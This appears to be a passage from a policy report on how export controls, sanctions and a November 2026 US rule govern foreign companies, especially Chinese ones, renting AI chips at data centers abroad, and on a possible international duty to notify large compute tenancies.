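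The regulation's definition of technical assistance seems more likely to cover remote access because it includes "any other technical service". Article 8 can require authorization for assistance with listed items intended for certain weapons or military uses, and a provider that knows of such a use must notify the authorities. Renting out chips is still an awkward fit, since the definition's examples, such as instruction, advice and training, mostly involve passing on skill. National authorities could disagree about this. DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) complains that they already interpret "export" differently for intangible transfers. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies, which would benefit from simpler rules, but the complaint suggests that an international agreement should define "export" if it uses the word.

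Global Affairs Canada's cloud guidance, *Notice to Exporters No. 1159*, bases the need for a permit on whether there is a reasonable possibility that a person abroad could examine the technology. The owner needs no permit if safeguards make this unlikely enough. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, summarises the standard as no more than a remote possibility of disclosure, and advises customers to check whether the host country could force the provider to reveal data. Canada's test is a judgment of risk, while the American exemption lists technical conditions. Both concern strangers reading a customer's files and do not address what the customer may compute.

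### Controls on services

Rules on services are a closer precedent because they do not require an item to change hands. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on arms exports, treat performing a defence service for a foreign person as an export, whether it happens in the United States or abroad (*22 C.F.R. § 120.50*). A defence service is, broadly, help with making, maintaining or using military equipment. For example, an American engineer who travels abroad and helps a foreign army repair a missile has made an export, even if the engineer brings no equipment.

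Sanctions law can apply directly to cloud services. The US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) has an authorization for internet services that lets cloud companies provide access to people in Iran if they carry out checks. OFAC (2024) explains that this can cover a company whose non-Iranian customers serve Iranians through its cloud. Such a company would not need authorization if the law covered only goods.

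Section 744.6 of the EAR controls services as well as items, restricting support by "US persons" for certain weapons and military-intelligence activities. BIS confirmed in 2009 that the section applied to cloud computing, although the service was otherwise outside the EAR. An American provider then needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that the service would do so. In its 2025 statement, BIS applied the section to Americans whose work may help train AI models for companies based in D:5 countries, if they know that the models will have one of the prohibited uses.

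Section 744.6 is a poor tool for controlling ordinary rentals for two reasons. It applies to US persons, so a Malaysian operator with no American staff or contractors may fall outside it even if all its chips come from Nvidia. It also depends on knowledge of the customer's purpose, which a provider renting out whole machines often lacks. BIS warned companies in 2025 not to deliberately avoid learning that purpose, but an operator can ask the right questions and still not learn what a finished model will do.

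### How close is rented compute to released technology?

The argument for the analogy depends on what the foreign party can do once it has access. According to University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, universities fall under the deemed-export rule because working in a laboratory is an effective way to gain access to sensitive technical information. Controls on AI chips likewise aim to keep certain companies from using large amounts of computing power, which a cloud tenant can use without importing any chips. BIS (2026) used this argument when it announced the November rule, saying the rule would bring protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments.

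However, a government cannot recall knowledge. The engineer in California will still understand the production process after she leaves the company, and she can teach it to others. A tenant loses access when the contract ends and has not learned how to make the chips. This is a good reason to regulate rentals less strictly than releases of chip designs, but a weaker reason to leave rentals out of notifications altogether, because the tenant can keep the model it trained.

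Compute is also easier to count than technology, because two tenants cannot have exclusive use of the same chip at the same time. If an operator with 20,000 chips reserves 16,000 for one tenant, at most 4,000 remain for everyone else, and an inspector can check the reported tenancies against the total. No such total limits transfers of technology, because a company can give the same blueprint to ten customers and still have it.

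A tenancy therefore resembles a temporary change of end user more than a release of technology. It is most similar to an in-country transfer among the EAR's general definitions, except that a tenancy has an end date. Deemed exports are still a useful precedent for looking beyond the recipient's location.

### What a notification duty could borrow

The 2006 Wassenaar guidance recommends that exporters record what controlled technology they transferred, between which dates, and the end user of every licensed transfer, and that they show these records to the authorities on request. A cloud operator could keep the same records for each large tenancy, listing the amount of computing power instead of the technology. The records would have to include tenancies that need no licence, since most rentals outside the American rules will not need one.

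Wassenaar also asks governments to define when an intangible transfer occurs. For rented compute, a practical choice is the moment the operator activates the tenant's access. The EAR's treatment of passwords partly supports this choice, because it regulates the step that makes a release possible. The contract's signing date would be less reliable, as the cancelled Indonesian lease showed.

States could follow the model of deemed exports and base reporting on the recipient's nationality, even when the recipient is inside their own territory. Reporting would then cover a foreign-owned tenant whether it logs in from abroad or from an office next door to the data center. The United States has tried a related procedure for individuals, a "Foreign National Review" for computer technology, which BIS's *Computer Technology and Software Eligible for Export Under License Exception* (2004) introduced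 and BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) removed.

The effectiveness of nationality rules depends on how well compliance is checked. The Commerce Department's inspector general warned in a 2004 report that deemed-export controls might not stop transfers of sensitive technology to foreign nationals. BIS later addressed the report in a set of questions and answers. A large compute rental is easier to check than a conversation between colleagues, which may leave no record, because the rental leaves a contract, payments and server logs.

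Existing arrangements for sharing information between governments are a less useful model. The Wassenaar guidance supports voluntary exchanges about suspicious attempts to acquire controlled technology, but a lawful rental to a well-known company may not look suspicious. Reporting changes in who rents the compute would therefore have to be compulsory and cover routine business.

The service controls show that a reporting duty can apply when no item moves, but their knowledge test would be a poor trigger. If operators had to report only customers they knew were training for a prohibited purpose, they would not report the customers they knew least about. The size of the tenancy is a better trigger because the operator knows it before the first job runs.

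## How did the United States try to reach foreign cloud customers before November 2026?

Between 2021 and early 2026, the United States tried three ways of reaching foreign customers who rented chips. It proposed requirements for cloud companies, attached conditions to chip sales, and considered a bill to extend export law to remote access. The first two would have given the government the names of foreign customers, but the cloud requirements never took effect, and the sales conditions covered only chips sold to China and Macau.

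### Identity checks at American cloud companies

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. The order was meant to counter hacking by foreign criminals and intelligence services, who were renting American servers to attack American targets. Investigators often could not identify them. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities.

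President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Its threshold of 10^26 operations was provisional and came with a further condition on cluster size.

Commerce combined both orders in a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required providers to record each foreign customer's contact details, means of payment and internet addresses, and to identify any beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company). Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make the same checks. If a foreign customer trained a model covered by the rule, the provider would have had 15 days to identify the customer to Commerce and describe the training run. Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict or refuse accounts for particular people or countries.

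Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that honest foreign customers would move to non-American providers, while criminals would use stolen identities. They also objected to the cost, to the collection of personal data, and to a reporting duty that depended on what customers were computing, which providers often do not see. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. This removed the basis for the training reports, but Order 13984 remained in effect.

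The objection about lost customers was strong because the proposal applied only to American providers and their resellers. Tencent's 15,000 chips at Datasection, a Japanese company, would normally have been outside it, even though Nvidia designed the chips. A duty to notify would have the same gap if it covered only some countries' cloud companies, so it should apply to every operator of a large cluster in a participating state, whatever its nationality.

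### Controls on chip buyers

In October 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips were going somewhere else. A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance therefore needed a licence to buy the chips for a data center in Johor. But companies generally understood the rule to let a Malaysian-owned company buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance, until BIS interpreted it more broadly in November 2026.

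When BIS published the control, it asked for comments on how to deal with Chinese companies that used IaaS to get around it.

The ultimate-parent test suits a sale, because the seller can investigate the buyer before delivery. A data center may rent the same chip to dozens of companies over the chip's working life, so a check at the time of sale soon goes out of date. To meet a notification duty, operators would have to repeat the check whenever a large tenancy begins or the tenant's ownership changes.

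The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader, requiring licences to export advanced chips to most of the world. It limited how many chips each country could receive and offered easier terms to data center operators that accepted security and reporting conditions. It also controlled the weights of the most capable closed models. A cloud customer that trained such a model abroad could therefore have needed a licence to send the weights home, which controls on chips alone would not have required.

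The rule's cloud provisions were never tested in practice. Tan describes them as limited steps that the Trump administration suspended before they took effect. In the Congressional Record (2026), Representative Gabe Amo says that Trump rescinded the rule and put nothing in its place. According to IAPS, however, the administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and has since not enforced it. A company could therefore still find detailed duties in the regulations that nobody expected it to perform.

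Foreign governments had no say in the rule or its suspension. An international duty to notify needs its own legal basis in each participating state, because a duty that exists only as a condition of American chip licences can disappear when American policy changes.

BIS published its guidance on AI chips on 13 May 2025, the day it announced the rescission. The guidance included the policy statement warning companies about customers training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A companion document listed warning signs of diversion, such as a data center that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered.

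Like the older controls on services, the policy statement depended on what the provider knew about the customer's purpose. It therefore created no record of ordinary rentals by Chinese customers, which were the great majority of the Chinese rentals described in the press. A duty to notify would have to include these ordinary rentals.

### The list of remote users in the January 2026 rule

In January 2026, the United States began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) also covers AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. Its main conditions concern American supply, total shipments to China and independent testing of the chips, but several others deal with remote access.

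The exporter must confirm that military users and certain other prohibited parties will not get remote access. It must give BIS a description of the Chinese recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. It must also list the intended IaaS users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, as well as companies located elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places.

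If a recipient rents out the chips, the exporter has to verify that the recipient will not transfer weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence, or without BIS's authorization. The recipient also may not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

This list of users is the closest American precedent for a declaration of tenancies, because it names the parties and identifies the ultimate parents of subsidiaries. It has three weaknesses as a declaration of this kind.

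The list reflects the applicant's intentions when it applies. Suppose a Chinese cloud company names 40 customers, imports 10,000 H200s, and six months later rents 4,000 of them to a Russian-owned company that was not on the list. The rule does not expressly require the cloud company to add the new customer. The limit on transferring weights might give it a reason to ask BIS first, but in an ordinary rental the tenant downloads the weights itself, and the rule does not specify whether the cloud company has then "transferred" them. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of what applicants certify, but a list that was accurate when submitted can be out of date by the time the chips are running.

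The list also has no minimum rental size, so it includes someone in Shanghai who rents one chip for an afternoon as well as a developer who rents 4,000 for a year. A large Chinese cloud company would have to predict thousands of small customers, most of whom could never train a frontier model.

The rule's last weakness is that its case-by-case review covers only exports to China and Macau. An exporter has to identify the remote users of chips in Shenzhen, but the rule does not require this for chips that a Malaysian company buys for Johor. Yet most of the large leases that caused concern in Washington were in Southeast Asia.

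There is also no evidence yet of how well the conditions work. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The rule is still a useful model for what a notification should contain, provided that operators have to update the list when a large tenant arrives or leaves.

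### The Remote Access Security Act

These measures all worked around the limits of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes controls on exports, reexports and transfers within a country. BIS had concluded in opinions since 2009 that renting out computing power generally did not count as any of these. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access as a separate activity that BIS could control.

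The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) reached the Senate in September 2024 and went no further. The trade lawyer Scott Wise reports that the House passed a new version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate's version, S. 3519, has two sponsors from each party, but its text is considerably narrower. The table compares the House's *Remote Access Security Act* with the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

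| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under the 2018 Act | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia; companies located or based there, or with an ultimate parent there; people under those governments' jurisdiction |
| Means of access | Any network connection | IaaS |
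| Customer's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Risk that Commerce must find | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | 10 years |

The House version would allow BIS to require a licence for a French developer such as Mistral to use an American cloud, if Commerce found a serious risk. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the bill more narrowly, telling the House that it covered "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That definition is in the Senate version but not in the text the House passed.

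The Senate version applies only when the customer connects from outside the United States, so a Chinese company's engineers in California could log in to a cluster in Texas or Malaysia without falling under its definition of remote access. A reporting duty based on the tenant's nationality, modeled on the rule for deemed exports, would avoid this gap.

Neither version would require cloud companies to report their customers. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that BIS would have to decide in later regulations which chips, countries and uses to control. Freshfields reads the House version as requiring at least negligence about remote use of the item, a lower standard than the actual or likely knowledge required by many existing controls. Wise expects cloud companies would need stricter customer checks and records of individual transactions. The Senate version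 would require Commerce to report publicly after a year on how the law was working, but not on who was renting what.

The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That could help a company that worries about breaking a confidentiality promise to a customer. The bill would not give Commerce information about large tenants whose providers suspect nothing.

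The Senate version covers only IaaS, so IAPS wants it to cover managed training platforms too. Its proposed wording includes any managed service on which a customer can "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. IAPS would keep the limit to items on the Commerce Control List so that BIS does not gain power over ordinary online services.

IAPS is more cautious about the House version, whose wording seems broad enough to include finished software that customers use online. BIS could then control who sends requests to an American AI model, as well as who rents the chips. IAPS does not rule this out, and suggests that Congress could use the bill to settle what BIS may do about access to models. But regulating access to models is a separate decision from regulating the rental of compute, and a legislature could easily make it by accident. The definition in a notification agreement should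 depend on whether the customer can train or modify a model, since companies can rename a service more easily than they can change what it does.

### The case for and against closing the gap

Supporters of the bill mainly argue that the rules should treat renting chips like buying them. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga told the House. A letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates (ARI 2026) cites press reports that iFlytek, a Chinese company under American sanctions for human rights violations, had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. If a sanctioned company can rent computing power it may not buy, the hardware controls mostly determine where the chips it uses are located.

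The letter also argues that commercial use is hard to separate from military use. It cites a review of thousands of Chinese military contracts for AI, in which nearly three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership. The review is good evidence that the Chinese military buys AI from civilian companies, but it does not show how many of them rent chips abroad or whether they used those chips for military work.

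Some also argue that closing the rental market would give the United States more bargaining power. Tan reports that the United States has gained concessions from China, including access to rare earth minerals, partly by suspending newly expanded export controls. Chinese companies that can rent the best chips have less need for American licences, so closing the rental market would make those licences more valuable. Opponents reply that the United States can cut off rentals only once, and should save the threat until Chinese AI looks more dangerous. China might also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, though American tariffs were also a reason.

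Critics' warning about lost customers has a precedent. Congress placed commercial satellites under the arms export rules in 1998, and foreign manufacturers responded by building and advertising "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the 1998 measure fears that new chip restrictions would have the same effect. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

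The comparison is weaker in the short term than he suggests. Satellite makers could find other suppliers, whereas Chinese chip companies cannot yet meet demand at home, and Tan notes that they have few chips to export. The risk grows over the five to seven years of a typical Southeast Asian contract. An operator planning a new building in 2027 might reasonably prefer slightly worse chips that it can rent to anyone.

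Foreign governments object to American controls applying on their territory. Data centers in Malaysia or Indonesia would have to check customers and refuse some under American law, and the host countries would lose the revenue. Tan expects this would worsen the disputes with both allies and adversaries that the Biden administration's chip controls had already caused. A mutual duty to notify would be less of a problem, because each government would collect information from operators on its own soil and no operator would have to turn customers away. Operators might still lose tenants who value secrecy.

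Some critics would rather keep Chinese companies on American clouds for intelligence reasons, since US law allows the government to collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Tencent's lease from Oracle, an American company, but much less so for rentals from an Asian operator such as Datasection. Tan himself leaves open whether the intelligence is worth the risk.

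IAPS and the other advocates also disagree with Tan about how much BIS needed the new law. They say it was necessary to make BIS's authority clear. Tan argues that BIS could already restrict rentals at foreign data centers by attaching conditions to chip exports, as it then did in the November 2026 rule. BIS cannot do this when chips are sold to an American company for a data center inside the United States, because the sale is not an export and there is no export licence to attach a condition to. The bill would therefore matter most for Chinese tenants of American data centers, about whom there is the least public information.

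### The bill's status in December 2026

The bill had not passed the Senate by November 2026, but companies were already acting on the possibility that it would. Nvidia warned chip buyers about their legal exposure under the bill and said it would stop selling to those that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A percentage is a strange limit if the concern is frontier training, because it lets larger operators rent out more chips. An operator with 100,000 chips could rent 50,000 to a single Chinese developer, while one with 4,000 could rent out only 2,000. Nvidia has also lobbied against limits on Chinese access to overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

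By then, Congress was moving the main idea into another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns chip sales to China. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed on 9 November that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centers. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate's Remote Access Security Act, backed the remote-access provisions.

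Accounts of the new text differ. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them, but Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months. When Eastland wrote, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the remote-access provisions had a good chance of becoming law. Commerce had already issued its own rule under the existing Act.

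## What does the United States rule of November 2026 require?

Since 19 November 2026, a data center outside the United States has needed an American licence to start renting large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. This applies even if the chips were installed years ago and the operator is not American, as long as the chips fall under American export controls. BIS issued the requirement as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, following a presidential order.

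The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), presents the rule as a logical extension of the controls that already kept these companies from buying the chips. BIS said in its announcement that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. BIS still decides the licence applications, so the disagreement makes it harder to predict how strict BIS will be.

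### Chips, customers and the threshold

The new section 744.24 of the EAR applies to anyone who exports or reexports covered items, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know the items are going to a data center that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the EAR's measure of a chip's peak speed, weighted by the bit length of the operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold, so a tenant with 16,000 of them would have about 21 times the threshold amount.

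The rule covers advanced AI chips, the computers and servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Foreign products are normally exempt from the EAR if American components are a small enough share of their value. Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies may not rely on this exemption if they know of a prohibited end use at any point in the supply chain. In that case, a server built in Taiwan around American chips is still controlled.

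A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which has 22 members. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies that are merely located in those places or that people there own or control. Jones Day seems to have merged the licence requirement with the customer checks, which do cover ownership and control.

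The threshold seems to apply to all covered companies at a data center combined, since WilmerHale describes it as a count of the access they receive there. If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same operator, each would be far below the threshold, but together they would exceed it.

The rule also combines the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads over a network as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator cannot avoid the control by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of three networked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest.

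The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS wants suppliers to consider tenants from other countries that train models for a Chinese company, take part in such training, or provide models to such a company. If a Singaporean company rented 2,000 H100s to train a model that Alibaba had ordered, the operator would need a licence because the computing power is for Alibaba. The wording about providing models could even cover developers that sell ordinary AI services to Chinese customers.

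No licence exception applies unless BIS creates one, and BIS decides applications case by case. It can also tell individual companies in writing that particular shipments need a licence.

### What suppliers must ask

A knowledge test usually favours companies that ask few questions, even though "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. To remove this advantage, BIS says in a note to section 744.24 that it expects suppliers to obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks and to be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone from a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers. According to National Law Review, BIS added ownership to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

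If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Suppose a server maker receives an order from a Japanese operator that has promised its clients confidentiality. The operator may have no Chinese customers, but the server maker cannot safely ship without a licence until it has enough information to rule them out.

Such cases may be common. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, said most operators in Malaysia have confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Co-location operators, which house other companies' servers, may not know who ultimately uses the computing capacity.

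The presumption gives suppliers the most influence while an operator is still buying chips. Once the chips are in place, the supplier has nothing left to withhold from an operator that does not plan to expand, so that operator has little reason to keep answering questions. National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would detect a change of use after delivery.

### A new tenant in an existing data center

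If a data center starts providing covered companies with compute above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer must obtain a licence. According to WilmerHale, this applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt, so Oracle would need a licence before starting a new lease in Malaysia on the scale of Tencent's.

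If all the customers of the earlier data center in state H, which has 20,000 H100s, are German or Japanese and do no work for Chinese companies, the operator needs no licence to serve them. If it wants to give a company whose ultimate parent is in China access to 16,000 of the chips, it must obtain a licence before activating that access. State H's register of chips would not change, but BIS would have received an application, which presumably names the company.

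An application of this kind contains much of what a notification of a new tenancy would. However, it covers only tenants connected with the listed countries, so a French developer could replace a German one without anybody informing BIS. Ending a tenancy does not require a licence either. The application goes to Washington, so state H would learn about the tenant only if the operator or the American government told it.

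According to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), section 744.24(e) requires a supplier that ships covered items without a licence to warn the buyer in advance that later use above the threshold for covered companies will require one. The supplier must also explain that whoever uses or transfers the items in this way must obtain the licence, and tell the buyer to follow BIS's guidance on customer checks.

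This duty applies only to transactions on or after 19 November, so the operator of an older cluster may never receive a warning, even though it also needs a licence to take on a large Chinese tenant. A reseller that rents capacity without receiving any hardware would probably not get one either.

### Existing Chinese tenants

Data centers that provided covered companies with "significant" compute before the rule's publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions" (section 744.24(b)(3)). Applying on time may not be enough if BIS is slow, because they must have the licence by the deadline.

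WilmerHale points out that BIS does not define "significant" in this provision, although it appears to mean the 12 million TPP threshold, and does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. An operator could therefore argue that continuing an old lease is not a change of use and does not break any rule. On that reading, BIS is threatening to cut off the operator's future supply of chips, which would hurt a company planning a new building far more than one with no plans to expand.

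### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply if covered companies use the compute exclusively for a commercial recommender system. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content based on users' behaviour, their past transactions or the attributes of the items. Shopping sites use these systems to choose which shoes to show a customer, and video apps use them to choose the next clip. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. BIS considers recommender systems less of a threat to national security.

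To use the exception, a company must file an online report with BIS. The exception is the only part of section 744.24 that lets a large Chinese tenancy go ahead after a report instead of a licence, so it is closer to a duty to notify than the licence requirement is.

The exception will be difficult to enforce. Training a language model for a single night would end the exclusive use that the exception requires, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not be able to detect it. The report could still be useful, because BIS learns from it that the tenancy exists and what its stated purpose is, and investigators could later compare this with other evidence.

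### Licences and monthly reports for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, whatever their intended use. BIS sees a higher than normal risk in these countries that companies will divert chips. BIS considers the effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also mentions a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but BIS's summary lists only the five countries.

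Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive the chips without this licence if the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product and its export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month.

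These reports would be a good model for a declaration of chips, because they cover quantity, performance and ownership. They are less useful for tracking tenants, because they describe shipments. If Microsoft imported 10,000 chips into Johor in March and rented them to a Malaysian developer in June, the supplier would have reported the March shipment, but the rental would not require a new report.

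The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts that, under the exemption, local and other non-American operators in Singapore will face strict licensing while Amazon, Microsoft and Google get easier terms. The exemption could also increase the share of the world's AI compute that American companies own.

### Rentals that need no licence

The new controls do not cover data centers in the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. Tencent could therefore rent 16,000 chips in Texas without the operator needing a licence under this rule. Any count of Chinese tenancies based on American licences would omit those in the United States.

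In the same document, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, so those controls no longer restrict a tenant's download of the finished model.

The table shows how the new provisions apply to a data center with 20,000 H100s, assuming no other tenants are connected with the covered countries.

| Event | What the new provisions require |
|---|---|
| A supplier delivers the chips to a Malaysian-owned operator in Malaysia | A licence, whatever the use |
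| A supplier delivers them to an American-owned operator in Malaysia | A monthly report and a warning to the operator |
| The operator, in Malaysia or Japan, starts renting 16,000 chips to a Chinese company | A licence |
| It rents the 16,000 chips to a Chinese company only for recommending products | A report |
| It rents 500 chips to a Chinese company | No licence, because the tenancy is below the threshold |
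| It replaces a German tenant with a French one | Nothing |
| An operator in Texas rents 16,000 chips to a Chinese company | Nothing |

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers every part of the rule, because BIS now appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) likewise described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority. This is only modest evidence that BIS lacks the authority for the rule, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

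BIS's legal argument depends on the concept of an in-country transfer, which does not require the chips to move. If renting chips to Tencent is a new end use, BIS can require a licence for it under the existing Act. An operator could reply that the end use has not changed, because it bought the chips to rent them out.

BIS has a stronger legal basis for regulating suppliers than for regulating some foreign operators. When a supplier ships new chips abroad, an export takes place under any definition, and BIS has long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Its position is weakest when a foreign operator received its chips years ago, without a licence or a warning, and has only changed customers since. A court could therefore uphold the duties on suppliers and reject some of those on operators. Congress could settle the question for the future by passing the remote-access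 provisions in the defence bill.

### Were the large leases already illegal?

BIS also claims that some past rentals broke the law. The October 2023 control on chip buyers, section 744.23 of the EAR, applies to chips "for an entity" from China or another covered country. BIS now reads these words to cover chips in a data center where such a company is the only or primary remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total compute. It says the control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to the company itself. Holland & Knight reports that companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

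The wording partly supports BIS, because "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". A data center that a Malaysian company builds and fills with chips to serve only ByteDance can reasonably be described as "for" ByteDance.

BIS does not seem to have read the control this way at the time, since in 2023 it asked for comments on how to deal with Chinese companies that rented chips. Its 2025 warning about military and weapons uses would also have been strangely narrow if BIS had believed that serving any Chinese majority tenant already required a licence. National Law Review predicts that the claim will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centers "contestable".

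The 50 per cent test can also cover a small rental and miss a much larger one. A Chinese company that rents 60 H100s in a building with 100 would fall under the older control, as BIS now reads it, although 60 chips are far below the new threshold. A tenant with 16,000 chips in a building with 40,000 would fall outside it, because it uses only 40 per cent. The new section 744.24 solves this problem for future rentals by using an absolute amount of computing power.

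The claim about the past may weaken the 90-day provision. An operator that applies for a licence to keep a Chinese tenant discloses to BIS that it has been serving that tenant, and perhaps that the tenant uses more than half of the building. Some operators may prefer to end the lease quietly or continue it without telling BIS.

### Will foreign operators comply?

Operators that want to keep buying American chips have a strong reason to comply. BIS can put companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods, or temporarily prohibit exports to them. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. Moonshot's abandoned contract in Indonesia suggests that at least some customers expected the restrictions to have an effect.

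Existing leases are a harder case. An operator that cuts off a tenant such as Tencent might have to refund part of a large upfront payment. A foreign operator with enough chips for the next few years could decide that the rent is worth more than its chances of buying from Nvidia again. American officials would also have difficulty finding out that it had kept the tenant, because the operator may be the only party with a complete list of its customers.

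The rule will therefore probably affect new leases more than existing ones. Banks and suppliers can ask about a planned tenant before they lend money or ship chips, and the operator needs their cooperation. An operator with a full building and a paying Chinese tenant needs much less from them.

Financial analysts disagree somewhat about the cost to the industry. Royce Tan thinks the rule could delay some projects in Malaysia without changing the underlying demand for data centers. He wants the government to let operators report confidentially, so that it can identify affected facilities without exposing commercial secrets. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data centers suffer six months of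 disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

### Responses from China, Singapore and Malaysia

China objected the day after the rule's release. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Shenzhen that week, and the two countries' trade truce was due to expire in January. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* adds that the dispute could affect the two governments' first official talks on AI safety.

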